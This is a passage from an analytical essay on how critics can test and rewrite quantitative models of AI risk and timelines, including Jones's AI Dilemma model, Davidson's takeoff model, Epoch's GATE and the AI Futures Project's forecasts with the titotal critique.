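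A third critic might object that the model leaves out medicine. An AI that could raise growth to 10% might also cure diseases, and Jones considers the case in which it halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%. No value in the first four lines expresses this, because the model uses one discount rate for both futures. The critic has to rewrite two of the equations:

```
welfare(growth, deaths) = ceiling / (0.01 + deaths) - 1 / (k * (0.01 + deaths + k * growth))
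cutoff = 1 - welfare(0.02, 0.01) / welfare(0.10, 0.005)
```

With the curvature still at 2, the highest acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%, and the answer goes back to "deploy". Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so they can outweigh a much larger risk.

The rewrite also changes the effect of caring more about future generations. Jones lowers the rate of time preference minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%. In the original nine-line version, this cuts the highest acceptable risk from 4.9% to 2.4%, since extinction would destroy a more valuable future. In the rewritten version, it raises the limit from 29% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. If one user had the original and another had the rewrite, making this same change would move their answers further apart, and a list of their settings would not show why.

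A user can add uncertainty about the risk with another small edit. Suppose someone sets the curvature in the original model to 2, writes `risk = 0.01 to 0.15` and changes the last line to `deploy = mean(risk) < cutoff`. The mean is the figure to compare with the cutoff, as with Bates's survey. About 61% of the samples fall below the 4.9% cutoff, so most would support deploying. But the mean of all the samples is 5.4%, so `deploy` is false and the decision is to hold off.

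Jones assumed the danger exists, and says the yearly risks in his first model are "completely made up". The journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), comes close to the refereed model that Cowen had looked for, but it doesn't explain why an AI would kill anyone. It also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. A critic who disagrees could add a penalty for extinction to the equations. A penalty as large as the whole value of the future with AI would halve the 4.9% limit.

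### Rewrites outside Squiggle

Documented cases of critics copying and changing a public Guesstimate or Squiggle model of AI risk are hard to find. Guesstimate's list of good examples starts with its most popular model, which estimates how long it takes to get ready for preschool. The Squiggle Hub announcement mentions several small models by the developers and a few by friends. Its AI examples involve imaginary users, such as Ovidia, who estimates the value of alignment research, and Eskil, who imports her estimates to choose where to donate.

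Critics may still have rewritten these models, because typing new numbers into someone's Guesstimate model or copying Squiggle code into a private one leaves no public trace. So although these tools give critics the most freedom for the least work, there is almost no evidence of how critics use it.

People have rewritten models of AI risk with software other than Guesstimate and Squiggle. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* came with an Excel workbook, even though its argument depended on uncertain inputs. In March 2024 a blogger published *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), with code for some of the equations and plots. The copy on the forum LessWrong drew no comments.

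A month later, Houlden (2024) extended the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* to study how long society should pause before deploying AI. Jones had compared only deploying now with never deploying, although he noted that waiting might be best if safety research could lower the risk. In August 2025, sixteen months after publication, Houlden added a correction. The code for the pause results had stopped at a local optimum, a choice better than those near it but not the best overall, and new code found that pausing was optimal in some cases. Publishing the equations and code makes it possible to find such a mistake, but only if someone checks them.

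### Language models as modellers

Squiggle AI, a tool on Squiggle Hub, removes the need to write code. A user types a question, such as whether a charity's programme is worth its cost, and a language model drafts a Squiggle program. The software runs the program, sends any errors back to the language model to fix, and repeats this until the code works. Optional rounds then check the estimates for suspicious results and add explanations. At its release, a typical run took between 20 seconds and three minutes, cost 10 to 35 cents, and produced 100 to 200 lines of code that the user could then edit.

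Gooen said the tool had cut the time he needed to build a model from two or three hours to between 10 and 30 minutes. About twenty people tried it at three workshops and strongly preferred it to writing Squiggle by hand. Only 30 outside users ran it, for a total of 168 runs over several months. The developers had no quantitative measure of quality, partly because nobody knows the right answer to most of these questions. They warned that the drafts were overconfident and often left out important considerations, and that repeated runs of the same question could give very different results.

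One of their examples puts the social benefit of smoking for a teenager at $500 to $2,000 a year. Gooen called this estimate clearly overconfident, but liked that it made unconventional assumptions. The tool ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. Today's models would probably make fewer coding mistakes, but better code would not make up for missing evidence about the inputs.

The AMTAIR project starts from a text instead of a question. Meyer's (2025) thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes a program that turns written arguments about AI into Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of linked events, with a table for each event giving its probability under every combination of its causes. The MTAIR project built such diagrams by hand, and Meyer wanted to speed up that work.

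A language model first lists the claims in a text and works out which ones influence which. A person can check this structure before the model fills in the probabilities, using the author's own numbers where they exist and otherwise estimating from words such as "likely". The number of probabilities grows quickly, since an event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight conditional probabilities. Carlsmith's argument has only six probabilities, but the program generated over 100 questions about probabilities for it. Most of the answers therefore can't be Carlsmith's, and a critic who changed one might be disputing an estimate he never made.

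The part of the Carlsmith model that Meyer prints is also inconsistent. It lists a 20.8% probability that humanity is permanently disempowered and a 95% probability of catastrophe if that happens. Together these imply a 20% chance of catastrophe, but the listed figure is 5%. The 20.8% is the product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's first three premises alone, so it seems to have been assigned to the wrong event.

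The model also includes a 70% chance that companies deploy possibly misaligned systems, which is not one of Carlsmith's six numbers. In Meyer's policy example, mandatory safety certification cuts that chance to between 10% and 20%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from about 5% to 1.2%. The size of that reduction depends on the 70% starting figure.

Meyer did not test the program systematically. For another paper, about the dangers of near-term AI, two people with experience in formal logic each spent four to six hours building a network by hand. They agreed almost completely on the structure, but their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points. AMTAIR processed the same paper in under two minutes. The comparison helps show how much people read into phrases like "may intensify cyber warfare", but it measures the two people's agreement with each other, not the program's accuracy.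 Meyer left a full benchmark and tests with deliberately misleading texts for later. The project's roadmap, *From Prototype to Platform*, lists shared editing, comments on individual parameters and a history of changes as future features, all useful to opponents working on one model.

### The case for Python

When QURI released Squiggle AI, one reader questioned the need for a special language and suggested using PyMC, a Python library for statistical models, inside marimo, a notebook program that runs in a web browser. He thought such notebooks could be just as interactive. The code for a simple estimate might be slightly clumsier, but PyMC could handle far more complicated models, and QURI wouldn't have to maintain its own language and website.

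PyMC can also perform Bayesian inference, which means working backwards from data to the parameter values that would best explain them. *Squiggle early access* states that Squiggle doesn't support this.

Gooen answered that people had urged him to adopt promising software before, and some of it had not lasted. He said Squiggle's interface suited this kind of estimation and was easy to customise. He conceded that maintaining Squiggle was a lot of work, and said that Squiggle AI could be made to produce Python if users wanted it. Another reader thought Squiggle was for people who are comfortable with probabilities but not with complex code. An earlier essay, *What is estimational programming*, had said that users of a general-purpose language have to write out the Monte Carlo steps themselves.

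For arguments like Carlsmith's, the case for Squiggle is stronger, because there are no past AI catastrophes to fit a PyMC model to, and critics need above all to be able to read the model. PyMC is more useful for forecasting AI progress, where there are measurements to fit. Squiggle's advantage in readability has shrunk now that language models can write and explain Python.

Gooen seems to have come to a similar view of the market, if not of the language. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (Gooen, June 2026), he announced that the institute would stop developing new software and doing research, and that he was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. Asked why he hadn't turned the tools into a company, he said the market was small and he doubted Squiggle's appeal was strong enough, especially as language models improved.

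Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub will keep running. QURI has no full-time staff left, but a couple of part-time contractors will apply security updates and review outside contributions when they can. QURI has enough money for basic maintenance for at least four years. The announcement doesn't mention Squiggle AI, which depends on paid access to a language model.

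## What can critics test in the playgrounds for AI takeoff and economic growth?

Jones's model takes AI-driven growth as an input. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE instead try to calculate that growth, and when it starts, from assumptions about chips, algorithms and spending. Both have dozens of parameters, so few critics would rewrite them, but each came with a playground, a web page where users can change the settings and see new graphs.

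### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long takeoff would last. It defines takeoff as the time from when AI could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily do all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from switching to AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. A task can therefore count even if nobody has deployed AI to do it yet.

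The central quantity is effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. For the world's largest training run,

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

"Software" here means the efficiency of the algorithms. If researchers double it, the same chips can do twice as much. Because the three factors are multiplied together, their growth rates add.

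Davidson's best guess is that, with the algorithms of 2020, it would take 10³⁶ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) to train an AI able to do every cognitive task, and 10³² to train one able to do 20% of them. Takeoff is the time it takes to cross this 10,000-fold gap.

Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for the size of the gap is weak. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might be enough, which would make the gap about 100,000-fold. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggest a gap of only about 100-fold. He thinks anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold is plausible.

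How quickly developers cross the gap depends first on investment. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" once AI could do about 6% of tasks. Spending on hardware research then grows by 17% a year instead of 4%, and the share of the world's chips in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. He calls these assumptions "hacky", since the model doesn't include investors' reasons for investing.

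Each doubling of efficiency also takes more research spending than the last. Davidson's fit to past data suggests that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields roughly 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. The equivalent figure for hardware is about five.

Finally, AI starts to do some of the research. In a simplified version of the model, if AI does a share *x* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least

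1 ÷ (1 − *x*)

and at most

1 ÷ (1 − *x*)^(1 − 1/ρ).

The parameter ρ (rho), a negative number, sets how much the remaining human tasks limit overall progress. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. An AI that did half of all research tasks would then speed up research by a factor of 2 to 8. Faster research produces better AI, which does more of the tasks.

Davidson built up his estimate in stages, which show how much each part of the model matters:

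| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate with human investment only | 8 years |
| More careful treatment of human investment | 12 years |
| AI also does research and raises output | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 Monte Carlo runs | 3 years |

A critic who expects takeoff to last more than a decade could therefore get that result by assuming that AI won't speed up research, while keeping Davidson's other assumptions, including those about chips and budgets.

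### Settings that pull against each other

Users of Davidson's model can't get every combination of results they might want. A sceptic who doubts that takeoff will be sudden can slow it by widening the gap between the training requirements for 20% and 100% automation. But if she leaves the requirement for full automation unchanged, full automation also arrives earlier, because AI that can help with research is now easier to build.

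Davidson argues that three popular beliefs are hard to hold together: that AI will have huge economic effects before it can do everything, that full automation does not require an extremely large amount of computation, and that decades will pass between those economic effects and full automation. If AI is already worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, investment will rise and AI will speed up research, so the largest training runs will soon reach the computation needed for full automation, unless that amount is extremely large. A user who holds all three beliefs has to give one up or say which equation is wrong, which is more informative than adjusting a slider until the result looks right.

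The model is also less sensitive to some large disagreements than a critic might expect. With a training requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and the 10,000-fold gap, Davidson's table gives 2044 for full automation. Raising the requirement a thousandfold and widening the gap to a millionfold delays it by only six years, to 2050. In the Monte Carlo runs the median was 2043, with a 10% chance of full automation before 2030 and at least a 10% chance that it would not come before 2100.

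Davidson tested which parameters mattered most for the length of takeoff by moving each one from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The training requirement mattered most and the gap second most, and both are among the parameters with the weakest evidence. The penalty for having many researchers work in parallel ranked third, and the returns to software research ranked fourth.

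Davidson used his judgement to adjust his model's output into an "all-things-considered" forecast, which kept the median takeoff length at about three years but widened the range. The simulations gave a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of one longer than 12.5 years. He changed those durations to 0.3 and 20 years. His reasons were that AI might improve in a sudden jump and that the model ignores delays in gathering data and putting AI to work. Readers who disagree with the adjustment can dispute those two reasons.

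### How GATE differs

*GATE* has three modules, connected in a loop. The compute module turns investment into effective compute. The automation module uses effective compute to calculate the share of tasks that AI can do. The production module turns the work of people and AI into output, some of which goes back into AI investment.

Research in the compute module follows what economists call semi-endogenous growth, in which progress comes from research that gets harder as it goes on. For software,

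growth rate of *S* = θ × *S*^(−φ) × *I*^λ,

where *S* is software efficiency, *I* is yearly research spending, and θ is a constant that makes the starting growth rate match the data. With Epoch AI's defaults, λ is 0.14 and φ is about 0.11. Doubling the research budget therefore speeds up progress by only about 10%, and each time software efficiency doubles, the budget has to rise by about 74% to keep the same pace. A further term slows progress towards zero as software approaches 10,000 times its 2025 efficiency.

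The ratio λ/φ measures the returns to research, and its default for software is 1.25, as in Davidson's model. Epoch explains that growth can keep accelerating if returns stay above 1, while below 1 progress slows even as investment rises. The estimates it cites for software range from 0.5 to 5, so two people could choose values from that range and disagree about whether growth will accelerate.

In the automation module, AI does about a tenth of all tasks at the start of 2025. By default, this share doesn't rise until effective training compute reaches about 10^30.5 FLOP, roughly 70,000 times the largest training run at the start. After that, each tenfold increase automates an equal additional share, until AI can do all tasks at 10^36.5 FLOP. Running a system for longer on a task can substitute for up to about 300 times as much training compute.

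Epoch took the 10^36.5 figure from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the requirement from comparisons with the brain and evolution. Davidson used the same report for the Full Takeoff Model, so similar dates from that model and GATE would be weak evidence that either is right.

The two models differ in how they treat investors. Where Davidson sets growth rates for spending before and after the "wake up", GATE has a single imaginary planner who chooses how much the world spends on consumption, ordinary capital and AI. The planner maximises the well-being that a typical household gets from consumption over all future years,

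∫ e^(−(β − *n*)*t*) × *u*(*c*) d*t*,

where *c* is consumption, *u*(*c*) is the well-being it brings, *n* is population growth and β is a discount rate of 5% a year. By default, the planner knows in advance that AI will eventually do every task. The model therefore puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI immediately. Epoch calls this unrealistic in the *GATE* launch post.

The models also differ in how automation speeds up research. In Davidson's model, AI systems do research tasks directly, whereas in GATE the input to research is money, so automation speeds it up by making the world richer. Someone who expects AI to accelerate its own development before the wider economy changes much can test that idea in Davidson's playground but not in GATE, which has no equation for it.

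Sceptics can also misread GATE's switch for uncertain investors. A user can assign probabilities to different limits on automation, such as a 90% chance that AI never automates more than half of all tasks and a 10% chance that it automates all of them. Investors then spend less at first, but the simulation always uses the highest limit the user entered, so AI still ends up automating every task. To simulate a world in which AI stops at half, the user has to give all higher limits zero probability.

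The switch also contains an assumption about how investors learn that no slider would reveal. In Epoch's example, investors start with a 50% chance that AI stops at half of all tasks, 30% that it stops at 80%, and 20% that it does everything. When AI passes the halfway mark, the model splits the rejected 50% evenly between the other two outcomes, which raises them to 55% and 45%. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities, would give slightly different results of 60% and 40%.

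### Following one assumption to the growth rate

The production module is simple enough to work through by hand. It first combines the work done on every task, *T*ᵢ, into a total called effective labour,

*T* = (∫ *T*ᵢ^ρ d*i*)^(1/ρ),

and then combines that with capital *K* to get output,

*Y* = *T*^0.65 × *K*^0.35.

ρ plays the same role here as in Davidson's formula. Epoch's default is −0.65, based on studies of how easily businesses can replace labour with capital, and it considers values from −5 to −0.2 plausible. At −5, a few slow human tasks limit nearly all output, whereas at −0.2, abundant AI work on some tasks largely makes up for scarce human work on others.

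Suppose AI goes from doing none of the tasks to doing half of them over ten years, and there are enough AI workers that their half never causes a delay. To isolate the effect of ρ, suppose also that capital and the number of people stay fixed.

| Assumption | Effective labour | Output | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, ρ = −0.65 | 5.8 times | 3.1 times | 12% |
| Strong bottlenecks, ρ = −5 | 2.3 times | 1.7 times | 6% |
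| Weak bottlenecks, ρ = −0.2 | 64 times | 15 times | 31% |
| Default, but displaced workers never find new tasks | 2.9 times | 2.0 times | 7% |

Two economists who agree completely about what AI will be able to do could still expect growth of 6% and 31% a year. Neither of GATE's labour settings fits the view of the economist who worries about retraining, but she can see that the two extremes give 7% and 12%. The differences would probably be larger in the full model, because if bottlenecks make AI less valuable, the planner invests less in it, which also delays automation.

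Although this dispute is easy to locate, it is hard to settle because the studies behind the default come from economies in which people did almost all the cognitive work. Those studies may provide little evidence about an economy in which AI does half of it.

### What Golub wanted to change

Epoch asked for outside criticism before and after the launch, and thanked the economist Ben Golub and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for extensive reviews. Golub recommended publication and praised GATE for accounting for bottlenecks and physical limits, which he thought many technology leaders fail to take seriously.

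He said his only real disagreement was with the idea that AI workers accumulate like capital. He thought that algorithms, software and specialised equipment accumulate, and that people switch AI workers on and off as needed. He offered his other points as suggestions for follow-up work. One of the most important was about ρ, which the model keeps constant. He expected the relationship between people and AI to change as AI improves. AI that now makes experienced professionals more valuable by doing routine work for them might later supervise or replace them. He suspected that many of the model's qualitative predictions could change if ρ did. Users can give ρ different values in different runs of GATE, but can't make it change during a run.

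Golub also wanted to see what happens when investors' incentives differ from society's. GATE has a switch for undervalued research, but it only covers companies doing too little research. He pointed out that research can also harm others, for example through political instability or loss of control over weapons and biological hazards. Companies might then do too much of it, and society might benefit from slowing down. He called the study of such distortions the "lowest-hanging fruit" for later researchers.

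Golub also found the model hard to understand as a whole. He thought the best growth papers, such as Jones's, open with a simplified model that shows one big idea. After reading the GATE paper, he had no such version that he could briefly explain to a colleague. This matters for public debate too, because critics learn little from changing a result if they can't explain why it changed.

Even so, Golub defended writing down specific equations when so many of the assumptions are controversial, saying that they give people "a starting point to argue about". His own review supports this because he could say precisely that ρ should vary and that the planner ignores harms, which is far more useful than saying that the forecast seems too high.

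Epoch AI calls GATE's outputs conditional and says that the model is better for studying general patterns than for getting exact numbers. It also warns that the program can fail to find the planner's best choice, especially with unusual settings. An absurd graph may therefore come from a failed calculation rather than from the assumptions themselves. Epoch suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether the result jumps.

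### The defaults and later data

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduces the group's own simulation and compares the AGI dates from older models. With Davidson's original settings, the Full Takeoff Model gave 2040. (The 2044 in his table leaves out the option of letting AI think for longer, which he says makes the date about five years earlier.) With newer data on computing power and algorithms, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's default settings give 2034.

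The newer dates for Davidson's model depend partly on measurement and partly on judgement. Faster growth in computing power and algorithms alone moves full automation from 2040 to about 2034. The 2028 date also depends on a much lower training requirement, about 2 × 10³² FLOP, which follows if the AI systems of late 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks. A critic who accepts the growth data but rejects the 2.5% could use the model to see that this disagreement changes the date by about six years.

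The defaults for software progress now look the most out of date. Davidson assumed that software efficiency would double every two and a half years, while noting that most measurements showed faster progress. GATE's default is a doubling every 16 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts AI models and tests on a common scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or doubles in less than five months. Even the fastest rate in Epoch's plausible range for GATE, a doubling every eight months, is slower than that.

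If software efficiency grew a steady sixfold a year in GATE, it would reach the model's ceiling of 10,000 times its 2025 level in about five years. A user who raises the growth rate but not the ceiling would therefore be assuming that fast progress soon ends. Epoch chose a slower rate because it expected progress towards automating all tasks to be slower than progress on particular benchmarks. Evidence could change people's minds about whether that is still reasonable.

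Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave further evidence in December 2026 that algorithms matter more than these defaults imply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. That is less than twice the figure GATE uses for the largest training run at the start of 2025.

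Kaplan's account counts against the expectation that bigger training runs would drive most of the progress. It doesn't refute either model, since a user can assign more of the growth in effective compute to software. But if "software" covers every improvement that more computation can't explain, the model can fit almost any history, so a good fit is weak evidence for its forecasts.

Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Davidson's model can represent this because it allows a shortage of computing power for experiments to slow software progress. GATE divides its computing power only between training AI systems and running them.

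Data on the research feedback are also beginning to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In Davidson's simplified formula, automating 26% of research tasks would speed up research by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5. But Anthropic's measure relies on ratings by its own models and counts work that people still supervised, so it isn't the same as Davidson's share of automated tasks.

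Outsiders can't easily check the size of the speed-up. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. So the people best placed to set this parameter have data that critics of the models can't see.

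Critics can enter the newer figures only if a playground still works, and neither has been confirmed to work as of December 2026. One version of GATE's documentation includes an invitation to use the playground, while another no longer does, though it credits the people who built it. If the Full Takeoff Model's website is broken, programmers can use its public code instead.

### Disputes about catastrophe

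Neither model contains a term for catastrophic harm. In GATE, well-being depends only on consumption, and no setting gives AI a chance of killing anyone or taking power. Forcing the planner to slow down can therefore only make the typical household worse off. A user could make research less attractive to investors and see how much the delay reduces growth, but the results would leave out any safety the delay might bring. Jones's model includes a probability of extinction, so a user can weigh lost growth against added safety.

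Davidson says his framework can't predict "AI kills us all if it's not aligned", or when AI will become superhuman at deception, though he believes that by the end of takeoff AI could very likely disempower humanity if it wanted to. The playground can help people who disagree about how much warning there will be. If one person expects ten years between AI's first large economic effects and full automation, and another expects one, they can trace the difference to the gap, the research feedback or the growth of investment. But the model has no parameters for whether AI systems will pursue unintended goals or whether people could stop them, so people who disagree about those questions can't enter their assumptions.

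Carlsmith's argument shows roughly how much this leaves out. About 80% of Davidson's simulations reach full automation by 2070, the year Carlsmith used. The two milestones differ, but if a user replaced Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise with 80%, his total would rise from about 5% to 6%. Even certainty that the systems will be possible by then would raise it only to 8%. The speed of takeoff might matter more, since a fast one would leave people less time to notice and correct a failure. To include that effect, users would have to decide for themselves how far a three-year takeoff should raise Carlsmith's later probabilities.

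## What did criticism change in the AI Futures Project's timelines model?

The AI Futures Project has had to answer a much harsher critic than Golub. It also keeps a dated record of its forecasts, so outsiders can see which criticisms changed them.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story in which a leading AI company automates its coding in March 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of the year. To show why they found such early dates plausible, the team released a timelines model and its code, with separate sets of values from Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. The model estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

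The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's measurements of AI's time horizon. It has four steps:

1. Start from the 15-minute time horizon of a leading AI system in early 2025, at an 80% success rate, and assume that the next doubling takes 4.5 months.
2. Choose the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland chose ten years of work and Jurkovic chose six weeks.
3. Choose the shape of the curve. Lifland put 45% on exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45% on faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The other 10% went to slower growth.
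4. Shorten the wait, because AI will speed up its own development.

The third step has surprising consequences. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, then infinitely many doublings take only

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

AI would therefore reach an infinite time horizon at the start of 2029, even without the help in step 4. The table shows how long this would take from April 2025, also without that help.

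| Time horizon required | Exponential growth | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of work (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years of work (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | never | 45 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times Jurkovic's. The higher requirement delays a superhuman coder by more than two years on the exponential curve, but by only eight months on the faster curve.

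The second method starts from a forecast of when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. It then adds guesses about how long AI will take to close the gaps between passing a test and doing the job. With Lifland's values, the median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027 by the first method and December 2028 by the second. His own median was 2030, because he suspected that the model left out causes of delay.

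### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its roughly 300 lines of code. He mainly criticized the faster-than-exponential curve. The starting time horizon doesn't affect when the curve reaches infinity, because that date depends only on the length of the first doubling and the 10% reduction. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most common arrival date for superhuman coders was still mid-2026.

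At least one other outsider had already changed the same part of the published code. *The practical value of flawed models* describes how its author set the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero. With the other values at their medians, choosing exponential growth moved the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to September 2028.

titotal also thought the model had very little support from data. He fitted two curves to METR's 11 measurements, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other only a few months. The first method had about nine parameters, far too many for so few measurements to pin down.

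Some of his points were about plain errors. When he ran the model backwards, the formula for AI's help with research implied that a few years earlier, AI had made researchers slower than they would have been without it. A graph that the team had shared as its prediction hadn't come from the model. Although the write-up included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, the simulation used the forecasters' own guesses for when AI would reach the top score.

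He declined to offer a rival forecast, which he said would probably be just as shaky. He advised choosing plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI and avoiding ones that could go badly wrong.

### What Lifland conceded and what he defended

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied briefly at once. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which acknowledged several mistakes. The group had paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each.

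The most important mistake concerned how AI's help with research grows. Lifland estimated that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.1 at the start, and that superhuman coders would speed it up by a factor of 8.5. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of the two:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.1.

Lifland had meant to average only the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add the 1 back:

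1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.9.

The code had therefore overestimated AI's help along the way. Fixing this bug alone delayed the median by nine months. Together, titotal's and Johnson's corrections and a few small improvements by the authors moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

The group also apologised for the graph and later found another bug in it that titotal had missed. It pointed out that the real model had predicted slower progress in 2025 than the graph showed. New AI results that Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander had cited as support would have looked even more impressive next to the real prediction.

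Lifland admitted that one of his arguments about the curve was wrong and that the others were underdeveloped. But after more thought he decided that 45% had been too low. His main argument was that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, since a task's length is the time it takes a person. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. METR's researchers had made the same argument in their original paper.

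He also argued that long projects depend mostly on planning, splitting up work and noticing mistakes, skills that carry over between projects better than specialised knowledge does. An AI that could manage a 1,000-year project would need to learn little more to manage a 2,000-year one, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks depends more on specialised knowledge.

titotal had made a good objection to this in the discussion that followed his critique. With the model's median values, AI would go from projects of 1,000 work-years to projects of 10,000 work-years in about five weeks, before counting any help from AI with research. He asked what could cause such a jump, since computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time. Lifland's argument about infinite horizons shows only that the curve must bend somewhere. It doesn't show that the bend has already begun, or how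 sharp it is.

Lifland thought part of the dispute came from differing definitions. Some people treat the time horizon as a measure of how difficult a task is in itself, for example how many steps it has. They find an infinite time horizon absurd, because some tasks would be beyond any AI. Lifland used the term to mean only that an AI could do any task people can do, however long it takes them.

He also responded to the nanosecond experiment, arguing that the length of a doubling depends on how capable AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. By that rule, an AI that started at one millisecond would need about three years for its first doubling, not 4.5 months. This is reasonable, but someone who changed only the starting value in the code would have had no way to know about the rule.

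Lifland could not determine from data how sharply the curve should bend, so he tested his own intuitions. He estimated how much harder some doublings were than others before looking at what his answers would imply. Comparing hours with weeks implied that each doubling needs 7% less progress in effective compute than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%. He chose a median of 8% for the next model, partly because 30% fitted the past badly.

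He defended this use of judgement by arguing that people have to make some assumption about AI when deciding things like whether to go to law school, and that ignoring the subject amounts to assuming that powerful AI is far off. The group wrote that "the alternative to modeling is vibes", and that vibes plus a model are better than vibes alone. That is a good reason to make a forecast, but titotal had also complained that the graphs and appendices made this one look better supported than it was. The group mostly rejected that charge but added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

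### The December 2025 model

The group released the AI Futures Model on December 31, 2025, to replace both older methods. Some of titotal's complaints influenced its design. The group dropped the RE-Bench component and started the simulation in 2012, so that anyone can compare its early years with what happened. The model has three stages, and its sliders control different things in each.

The first stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff but doesn't have to be as efficient as a superhuman coder. The model still extends METR's trend, but it ties the time horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time, so a slowdown in chip supply delays progress. The main settings are the current doubling time, how much easier each doubling is than the last, and the time horizon an automated coder needs.

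The second stage is about research taste. One important slider sets how many times more valuable the best researcher's experiments are than a typical researcher's, and another sets how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. The stage ends when AI has the taste of the best human researcher and can do all AI research.

In the third stage AI improves itself, possibly until it is far better than people at nearly every mental task. A key question is whether each doubling in AI's contribution to research takes more or less time than the last. In the takeoff model that came with *AI 2027*, the ratio between one doubling time and the next was

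*b* = 2^(1/*r* − 1),

where *r* measures the returns to research. The old model used values from 1.56 to 2.77, so each doubling took between 64% and 78% as long as the one before.

In the new model's median case, with better research taste alone, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before (a ratio of 1.2). Doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations. In the rest, AI can still become superintelligent as computing power grows, but it usually takes longer.

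### Where the extra five years came from

With Lifland's median values and faster-than-exponential growth, the older model had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder. The new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the delay to four causes:

| Cause | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps less with research before it can automate coding | 2 years |
| New values for various settings, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
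| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Progress depends on computing power for experiments, not just on researchers | 1 year |

titotal's bug explains part of the two years in the top row. Another part comes from a formula for early AI help that is more cautious than the one Lifland had intended. The rest comes from diminishing returns. The older model had assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, although each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The authors say they hadn't realised they were assuming this.

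They don't credit any critic with the other three changes, which seem to come from their own review and new data. For example, about seven months of the one-year change in the second row came from slower growth in 80% time horizons than Lifland's old values had implied.

Criticism might account for about two of the five years, because corrections to the older model had already delayed its median by 27 months. The critics' share is hard to calculate exactly, since some of those corrections were the authors' own and the two comparisons start from different runs of the older model.

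### The setting that matters most

Kwa had complained that the new model was far too sensitive to the parameter for how much easier each doubling gets. Kokotajlo tested the same assumption with a simple sensitivity analysis, replacing the accelerating curve with an exponential one and keeping his other values.

| Growth in time horizons | Current doubling time | Coding fully automated |
|---|---|---|
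| Faster than exponential (Kokotajlo's choice) | 5.5 months | 2029 |
| Exponential | 5.5 months | 2034 |
| Exponential | 4 months | 2030 |

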